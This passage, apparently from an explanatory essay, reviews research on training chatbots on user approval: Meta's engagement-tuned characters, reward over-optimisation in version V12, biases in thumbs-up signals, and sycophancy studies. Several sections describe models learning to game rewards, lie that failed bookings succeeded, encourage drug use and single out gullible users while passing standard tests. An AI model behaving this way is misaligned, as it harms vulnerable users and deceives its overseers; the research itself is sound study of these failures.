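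Their judgments also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 predicted only 50.3% of the choices that annotators made while chatting in the next batch, about as good as a coin toss. After training on that batch too, it got 64.4% right. A company that never retrained its reward model would soon be optimising for something close to noise.

To find out whether a new version was better, Meta gave it to about 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who kept the current version. It reported two measures:

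- Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters at all. If users normally engage on 20% of days, a gain of 8.8% raises this to about 21.8%.
- Depth is the average amount of engagement per person, such as the number of messages sent, among people who engaged at least once.

Depth can be misleading because the mix of users changes. Suppose 100 people each send 20 messages, and a better model also attracts ten newcomers who send two each. The average number of messages per person falls by about 8%, although nobody sent fewer messages. A model that drives casual users away can raise depth in the same way.

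These are the results after the public launch, with approximate margins of error in brackets:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
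| V11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. Seven versions did increase breadth and seven increased depth, but only six increased both, and only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) increased both by clearly more than the margin of error. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (V14) and 19.4% in depth (V13).

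Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. V9 let users request pictures, and in a test against a text-only version this raised breadth by 1.7%, which was all of V9's gain. V10 let characters send pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its improvement. The larger gains in V11, V13 and V14 have no such obvious explanation.

A week is also too short to show whether the effect lasted. Some people may have chatted more just because the characters had changed, and the effect may have worn off by the following month. Meta's overall engagement grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't explain all of the growth.

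### Why V12 failed

The last two columns of the table show why Meta treats V12 as a warning. The win rate is how often a reward model rates the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same message. "User traffic" means conversations with the public, and "internal traffic" means test conversations by people such as researchers, content specialists and contractors.

V12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons with its predecessor on user traffic, the highest figure for any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. Users engaged no more often with V12 than before, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%.

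Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot into replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The chatbot had learned what scored well in one set of conversations without getting better at conversation in general. This is over-optimisation in a live product and fits the pattern that Gao and colleagues' formula describes.

The explanation is plausible but based on a single failure, and the fall in depth barely exceeded the margin of error. For a cleaner test, Meta could have retrained V12 with lighter optimisation and given both variants to users. It could also have asked people to compare V12's replies with V11's, as it did for the versions before launch, to see whether the replies had become worse or merely less engaging.

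Meta also blames emojis. According to the main text of *CharacterFlywheel*, emoji use rose sharply in V11 and V12, and Meta then changed its guidelines and data. But in the appendix, 16.7% of V12's replies contain an emoji, compared with 20.2% of V10's. The two figures may come from different sets of conversations. In any case, V11 supposedly had the same fault and was one of Meta's most successful versions.

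After V12, Meta decided that a new version's win rate should ideally be about 60% and should stay below 65%. This limits how much the chatbot can change in one round before new judgments come in. Nie and colleagues say that V13, V14 and V15 kept to the limit, but V14 won 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11, which came before the limit was set, was also above 65%.

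Meta also treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and on these eight versions it looks like the more useful of the two signs. The gap was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. A second reward model, which evaluated both replies together instead of scoring them separately, would have helped less. It gave V12 a win rate of 66.8%, against 64.0% for the successful V14.

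### Four biases in users' thumbs

Meta had hoped to train directly on predicted user reactions, and at first they looked promising. In a small study, the predictors of thumbs up and of continued chat mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues then found four problems:

- Users often skip the thumbs up when a character asks a clarifying question, and give it to the concrete answer that follows. The predictor therefore prefers long answers to questions.
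- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks, compliments and good nights are common. The predictor learns to reward these, and Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and requests for pictures. The predictor can do well by recognising the type, without judging the reply.
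- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

The first two problems directly distort the choice between candidate replies, favoring long answers over questions and gushing replies over plain ones.

The other two do less damage when Meta ranks several replies to the same message, because all the candidates share the same conversation and history. They mainly make the predictor look better than it is. Suppose users like 4% of replies in romantic chats and 1% of replies to picture requests. A predictor that has learned only to tell romance from picture requests will do much better than chance at guessing which replies received a thumbs up, but it can't help choose between two romantic replies. The shortcut could become harmful in reinforcement learning, where a chatbot might raise its score by turning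 an ordinary chat romantic.

Chai's continuation label has nearly the opposite bias about endings from a thumbs predictor, because it marks a "good night" message as a failure while the predictor marks it as a success. Meta used predictions of both signals to choose training examples, so the two errors may have partly cancelled out, although nobody tested this.

Nie and colleagues describe the four problems without saying how large they were, so we can't tell which mattered most. They say that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is an open question.

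### Meta's other safeguards

Meta also tried to stop the annotators' reward model from learning to reward superficial habits. It removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, and it checked whether features such as the phrase "I feel like" appeared more often in winning replies than losing ones. If they did, engineers could adjust the data before training exaggerated the habit.

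In one experiment, Meta deleted all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages, and Meta began cleaning up the conversations it used for training as well. Copying may well be the reason, but the reward model may also have given higher scores to exclamations and cheerful wording, which tend to come with emojis. The experiment doesn't rule that out.

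Some repetition still got through, and at one point "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. Meta wrote a program to remove overused phrases from its training examples and from the conversations used in reinforcement learning, which cut their use in live traffic by 60%. It also limited any one character to 3% of the training conversations to keep the most popular characters from dominating.

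These measures target the repetition that people complain about in AI writing, but there is little evidence of how varied the replies were overall. The appendix gives the share of formulaic replies for only two pre-launch versions (10.3% and 7.9%).

### What improved besides engagement

The chatbot kept its broad knowledge but got worse at programming and maths. V14, the last version with published results on standard tests, scored 84.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline. But it scored 55.8% on a set of short programming tasks, against 86.0% for Llama, and 58.7% on difficult maths problems, against 68.0%. These losses may not matter much for a character on Instagram, but they would be a serious drawback in a general assistant.

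Meta's headline score for following instructions rose from 59.2% in V2 to 84.8% in V7, but Llama had scored 87.5% before any of this training. Most of the gain therefore recovered what the early versions had lost. There is better evidence that the characters became more faithful to their assigned personalities. In mildly adversarial chats, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, as judged by a language model.

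Other improvements are harder to interpret. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8, and the characters became more cooperative and less preachy. Users probably welcomed these changes, but a chatbot that was becoming more sycophantic would show them too, and none of the production measures that Nie and colleagues list tests for sycophancy. They kept predicted thumbs out of reinforcement learning partly because of OpenAI's experience. That was a sensible way to avoid one known cause of sycophancy, but they still needed to check whether the replies flatter people.

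Meta's results are good evidence that a company can raise engagement over many rounds without ruining its model, if it keeps collecting judgments, watches for odd behavior and tests each version on real users. The results can't show how much each safeguard contributed, because Meta never ran the whole process without the safeguards. Meta was also reporting on its own product.

Engagement was the stated goal throughout. Nie and colleagues mention well-being among the purposes of Meta's characters but report no measure of it. Meta noticed the problem with V12 because people chatted less. An update that made people chat more while giving them worse advice, or taking up time they would rather have spent with friends, would have counted as a success, much as HH did in OpenAI's A/B test. Meta already assigns users to versions at random, so it could keep some on an older version for several months,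 then ask both groups about loneliness, sleep and whether they were happy with the time they had spent chatting.

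## Experiments on whether approval training is the cause

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's memory, data and rewards in a single update, and Meta never ran its process without safeguards, so neither case shows how much approval alone contributed. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on different signals and keep everything else the same. Several research groups have come close to this, mostly with small open models and simulated users. Others have examined versions of finished models saved during training to find when sycophancy appears, and one argues that approval isn't the main cause.

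### Thumbs from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Another language model played the users who rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated "thumbs down", trained the chatbot on these labels, and repeated the process with each new version. Their training method resembles DPO but learns from single ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of replies.

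They chose four situations in which they expected bad replies to please:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot that he wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes replies that support him.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, she has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
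- A user asks a political question that gives away his own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

The simulated users were designed to reward these replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would reward them. Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic. But the results show that training on approval can quickly override a chatbot's earlier safety training.

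In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful support, and the rest preferred sound advice. The background descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still singled them out without any mention of gullibility in the descriptions.

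Suppose an encouraging reply scores +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice scores 0. A chatbot that can't tell the groups apart would lose 0.96 points on average by encouraging everyone. One that can tell them apart gains 0.02 points on average by encouraging only the 2%. The KL penalty for changing those replies also applies to only 2% of conversations, so it shrinks along with the gain. The ideal trained model would therefore treat these users as if all users were like them. A real model needs enough examples to recognise the group, but the effect showed little sign of fading as Williams and colleagues made the group smaller.

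They also tried two remedies. Mixing in publicly available safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

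Standard tests often missed the problem. The trained chatbots usually scored about as well as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, with no difference when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful. A pre-launch sycophancy test like the one OpenAI promised in 2025 could therefore miss a model that harms only a small group of users.

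### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied approval in competitive settings by training two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two drafts. In one method, the models trained on the drafts that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

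GPT-4o then checked the results for false or harmful content. These are the text-feedback results, with gains in percentage points above an even split against the untrained model:

| Task and model in El and Zou | Gain in win rate | Misleading or false before training | Misleading or false after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
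| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most rates rose, but Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular. The rates rose only slightly in sales, where Llama's misleading pitches went from about 23 to 27 on 1,024 test products.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more precise than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The model that gained 6.3 points produced 5.7% more misleading pitches. The abstract's election figures even come from two different models.

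El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. On average, populist rhetoric again increased by 19% and misleading sales pitches by 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. Some of the harm therefore depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience.

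Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This almost exactly matches the simulated result, so the artificial audience predicted people's preferences well in this task. But no real customers supplied the training signal, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and penalise invented claims. They also didn't train a copy on randomly chosen drafts, so it is unclear how much of the change came from approval and how much from training a model on its own writing.

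### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined models that other developers had already trained. They chose three open families with saved versions from every major training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). A base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo and Tülu later also went through a type of reinforcement learning that normally rewards answers a program can check.

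The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user disputes it. The Perez test measures how often a model takes the user's side on matters of opinion, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validation and indirectness, in personal advice.

| Test and model in Yang and colleagues | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
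|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
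| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every comparison, the supervised version already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points. OLMo's largest increase on the Perez test, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, after preference training had ended.

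This is good evidence that preference training didn't create most of the measured sycophancy in these three families. Tülu's supervised version already had 92% of the Perez score measured after preference training, but that figure understates the role of preference training because it includes sycophancy the base model already had. The score rose by 12.7 points during supervised fine-tuning and another 7.2 during preference training, so preference training accounts for 36% of the increase across these two stages.

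Preference training raised OLMo's score on all three tests. OLMo was also the only family whose preference data scored clearly higher than its supervised data on Yang and colleagues' measure of sycophantic content. With only three families, this could be a coincidence, but it may mean the effect depends on which preferences a developer uses.

### Different tests, different origins

On SycEval, base models appear to give in very readily, while Yao and colleagues found that base models largely keep their answers when a user merely objects. SycEval's objections, by contrast, proposed a wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence, and half of them came before the model had answered. When Yang and colleagues let a base model answer first, they then gave it the label "Revised Answer:" to complete, which may itself have prompted a change.

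*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that moving an instruction from the user's pushback to the question could reverse a measured effect.

Yao and colleagues also distinguished how far a user's claim moves a model from how strongly the model favoured its original answer. If a model favours its answer by 2 points and a user's claim shifts the balance by 1.5, the model keeps its answer. If it favours that answer by only 1 point, the same claim changes it. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it change its answers less often, even if users' claims still move it just as far.

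With this method, they found that every base model already gave weight to a claim that came with the question, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. So this deference existed before post-training added the tendency to back down in conversation. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up confident answers nearly as often as uncertain ones. A single cause is therefore unlikely to explain every kind of sycophancy.

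Scores on ELEPHANT rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning, but Isley and colleagues have shown that tests of this kind can penalise a considerate reply that still tells the user they were wrong. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the base model learning to reply politely, as an assistant does.

### Is supervised fine-tuning free of approval?

Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Users' approval could have made a commercial chatbot more flattering, and an open model could then have learned the flattery by copying its answers. In Yang and colleagues' results, that sycophancy would appear to come from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the companies don't publish their training recipes.

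Training a model to imitate warmer replies can also make it less accurate, even without any new approval signal. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

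Training two of the models on colder versions of the same replies did little or no damage, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. If users like warm replies, approval training could cause similar errors even if raters never prefer a false answer to a true one. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the warm style themselves, so they didn't test this.

Yang and colleagues make a second argument from the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Supervised and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three families. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all supervised.

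Preference training depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so averages are a poor guide to what it teaches. Yang and colleagues report that preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than rejected ones in all three families, so the data did favour sycophancy to some extent.

Their measure may also pick up more than sycophancy. They derived it from prompts in which a fictional person describes himself and states an opinion. The datasets that scored highest often involved personas, named people and cheerful words such as "glad". In OLMo, artificially strengthening the pattern barely increased sycophancy in open-ended answers. The before-and-after test scores are therefore stronger evidence for their conclusion than the data analysis.

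### Why preference training can push either way

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy more common. In the notation used earlier, the share of replies that endorse a user's false belief rises if

average of e^(r/β) among endorsements > average of e^(r/β) among other replies,

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing the average rewards. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high-scoring replies can decide the outcome.

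For example, suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Every correction scores 1. Of the endorsements, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 5, so they average 0.5. With a strong penalty (β = 10), endorsements fall slightly, to 19% of replies. With a weak penalty (β = 1), they rise to 59%. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy in a lightly trained model and increase it in a heavily trained one.

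The result also depends on the earlier training stages. If the model in this example had endorsed the false belief in only 0.1% of its replies, training with the weak penalty would have raised this to just 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore supply the behaviour that preference training amplifies, so treating the two stages as rival explanations is misleading.

Shapira and colleagues also found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that this bias predicted how the model's behaviour changed. They describe most earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as observational.

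Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by changing only the judge's instructions. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony still rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite.

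After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral criteria. The gap between the paired copies had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to almost 3 points, and in all 20 pairs the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often.

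This experiment shows that a judge's criteria can cause sycophancy without anyone asking for it. But the researchers picked values likely to have this effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values, sycophancy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An AI judge also supplied all the approval, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

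In the same paper, a larger increase occurred without any training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

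Williams and colleagues show that models can learn harmful behavior when it earns approval. Yang and colleagues show that training on the preference data used for three open models usually added little sycophancy. Both findings can be right because the open models learned from prepared collections of preferred and rejected answers, while a company may train repeatedly on live users' clicks.

The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited differed in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preference for the more agreeable reply grew from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. Among Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The public votes therefore seem riskier to train on, but the researchers did not test this by training a model on either dataset.

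The evidence indicates that approval training can cause sycophancy when sycophantic answers win more approval and optimisation is strong enough. It isn't the only cause, and in the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, it usually wasn't the largest. Nobody has measured how much of the sycophancy in a large commercial chatbot comes from approval training.

These results also don't settle whether approval makes output repetitive or shallow. Yang and colleagues didn't measure variety, and the research by Liu mentioned earlier found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but DPO then reduced it. Preference training could therefore be a major cause of sameness in a model even if it is only a minor cause of that model's flattery.

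### An experiment that would decide it

A company with live users could take one chatbot after supervised fine-tuning and train three sets of copies on the same conversations. The first set would learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The second would learn from the same ratings, randomly shuffled among replies of similar length in similar conversations. The third would learn from experts' judgments of the same replies. All copies would get the same amount of training and end up about equally far from the starting model.

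Shuffling the thumbs would keep the number of likes the same but remove the information about which replies users had liked. If the first set became more sycophantic than the second, approval would be the cause. If both changed equally, the training process itself would be responsible. The third set would show whether training on the experts' judgments avoided the problem.

To settle the dispute about stages, the company would repeat the whole experiment with a second starting model, trained on answers written by people instead of by preference-trained chatbots. If sycophancy stayed low until the model was trained on the real thumbs ratings, that would be evidence against the view that supervised fine-tuning alone is enough to cause it. If sycophancy was high before then, approval would seem less important.

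The company would randomly assign users to the copies for several months and retrain each copy on new ratings from its own users. Judges who didn't know which copy had produced each reply would look for sycophancy, errors and shallow answers, and compare large batches of replies for variety. Users who received advice would report some weeks later whether it had helped. The company would need to analyze results for isolated or distressed users separately, since Williams and colleagues found that averages can hide harm to a small group.

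To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 4.2 points Yang and colleagues found, the company would need about 2,200 independent test conversations per group, assuming around half the replies were sycophantic. It would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs on identical data can turn out differently. Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly because of the cost and the ethical risks. A responsible version with real users would need their consent, exclude people in crisis, and stop any copy that began giving dangerous advice.

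## What expert judges add

Suppose a chatbot writes a short story and ends it with a paragraph explaining the moral. A reader who presses thumbs up approves the whole thing, ending included. A professional writer could press the same button, and her click would tell the developer no more about the ending than the reader's did. Developers can also give experts work that carries more information:

- **Comparing.** The writer reads two stories and picks the better one. Her answer has the same form as a user's vote, so the only gain comes from her skill and attention.
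- **Editing.** She deletes the last paragraph. The model's trainers now know where the fault was and what a better version looks like, with everything else left the same.
- **Writing criteria.** She writes "the ending leaves the moral unstated". A program can apply this to thousands of stories that she will never read. Developers call a list of such criteria a rubric.
- **Choosing examples.** She picks a few hundred stories she admires, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. She doesn't have to explain what they have in common.
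- **Blocking a release.** She reads 40 stories by a new model, notices that every one explains its moral, and says the model isn't ready. A like covers one story, so no number of likes would reveal this. The job is pointless if the company overrules her, as OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025.

### Trained readers and everyone else

Expert judges add little unless their tastes differ from other people's. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people without expertise in poetry a mixture of poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. Participants told them apart correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand. But the study had no expert group for comparison, and the version of ChatGPT it used is now several generations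 old.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested both expert and lay readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors and had it write imitations too.

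The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged her own work. These are the approximate shares of comparisons in which each group chose the AI excerpt:

| Readers | Prompted AI, quality | Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | Fine-tuned AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
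| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which overstate the preferences. For quality, the trained writers' odds ratio was 0.13, and the paper describes ratios of this size as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference. The writers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The same conversion reproduces the percentages the paper gives for the fine-tuned models.

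Even so, general readers and trained writers disagreed about which prompted excerpts were better written. Training a model on the general readers' choices would have pushed it further towards prose that the trained writers disliked.

The general readers also disagreed with one another. Their agreement about the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers' agreement was 0.41. Two general readers picked the same excerpt about 55% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, but we can't tell from the votes alone how much comes from each.

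The writers' agreement also calls for caution, because they had trained in similar programmes and the human excerpts they judged were written by one another. They may have been recognising good prose, or the kind of prose their teachers liked.

Fine-tuning reversed the writers' verdict. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable an excerpt was and how much the writers disliked it, and afterwards for almost none. The writers therefore seem to have been put off, at least in part, by a default style that the right examples can remove.

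General readers also liked the fine-tuned excerpts more, so pleasing experts doesn't have to mean losing users' approval. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted excerpts covered 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned ones covered 30 authors and one model. The excerpts were also only 450 words long, so they don't show whether a model can sustain a novel.

### Learning from a professional's edits

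Unlike a vote, an edit shows where a text fell short. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had corrected, making about eight edits to each. The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained small reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, treating the edited version as the better one.

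The models were tested on 4,729 judgments from five collections. The best one agreed with the human verdict 74% of the time on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 agreed 64% of the time, and GPT-4o, with no special training, agreed 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The average combines very different results. On one collection that pairs human and AI texts, the edit-trained model scored 99.8%, but software that only detects AI writing scored 100%. Comparing AI drafts with their edited versions is a fairer test of whether the model had learned about quality, since both versions began as AI text. On that test, the model scored 73% and the detector 57%.

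Four of the collections contained expert judgments, and the fifth contained public votes from Chatbot Arena. The edit-trained model scored 51% on those votes, about the same as chance. Learning what professionals would change in a draft barely helped it predict which draft the public would choose. No other system scored above 60% on the public votes, so many of these votes may be hard to predict.

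The researchers also tested whether the reward model could improve new writing. For each of 100 drafts, a model trained on the professional edits wrote 20 revisions, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked this revision, a randomly chosen revision and the original draft. The average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, where 1 is best. Choosing among the revisions produced most of the gain, since a random revision ranked only slightly better than the draft.

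The gap between the reward model's scores roughly indicated when to trust its choice. An individual writer agreed with it 55% of the time when two versions differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. But picking the best of 20 is only light optimisation, and nobody tested whether the reward model would stay reliable if a developer trained a chatbot extensively to maximise its scores.

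An expert can also mark a fault without correcting it. In their study of slop, Shaib and colleagues had expert writers highlight faulty passages in 150 news articles and say what was wrong with each. With such notes, a developer can address a specific fault, such as an irrelevant paragraph, instead of guessing why 40% of readers disliked an article. The faults that people call slop also matter to experts who aren't looking for AI. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measured recurring weaknesses in scientific papers and found that these measures tracked human reviewers' ratings more closely than AI detectors or automated reviewers did.

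### Asking a model to judge instead

Reinforcement learning can require millions of scores, more than any developer can have experts assign, so many developers use another language model as the judge. This would be an inexpensive way to apply expert standards if the model's scores matched those that experts would give.

AI judges often disagree with experts. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems. A Qwen model judging the same reviews for overall usefulness gave the human ones a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's a rating of 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would pick the human review about once in 280,000 comparisons. The judge did better on the narrower question of whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores correlated moderately with the experts' (0.55).

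*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas with ratings from automated evaluators, including language models and three of the best-performing reward models on a public ranking. No language model's ratings correlated with the experts' at more than 0.35 on any quality, so each model's ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The models gave nearly everything a middling score, and a reward that barely varies between ideas provides very little signal for training.

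Written criteria help because they replace "which is better?" with questions that a model can answer more reliably. Scale AI, which sells training data, reports that a model rewarded using rubrics scored 0.319 on a medical test, compared with 0.249 for one rewarded using a simple rating scale. Rubrics also worked at least as well as comparing replies with reference answers written by experts. Meta's *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025) assembled expert-curated rubrics for more than 1,600 requests.

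An expert can write down only part of what she knows. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote criteria for research problems before they had seen any AI-written papers about them. An automatic grader using these criteria later agreed with the experts on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had done what they asked. It also agreed on about 80% of the major weaknesses that the experts found and the criteria covered. On scientific quality and impact, agreement fell to about 69%. One expert complained that a paper didn't tell a story, a fair criticism that is hard to turn into a checklist. *Into the Unknown* recommends using the criteria to check necessary conditions and leaving scientific merit to people.

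### Meta's expert-aligned criteria

In September 2026, researchers at Meta described a way to get expert criteria without asking experts to write them. One of the researchers, Jason Weston, claimed on X that they had solved the AI slop problem, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). In October, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) published the full report in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

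They first showed that the usual judges do badly. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged which version was better, seeing each pair in both orders. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, they preferred the AI-written section in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5.6 designed a rubric for each section, the AI version scored higher every time.

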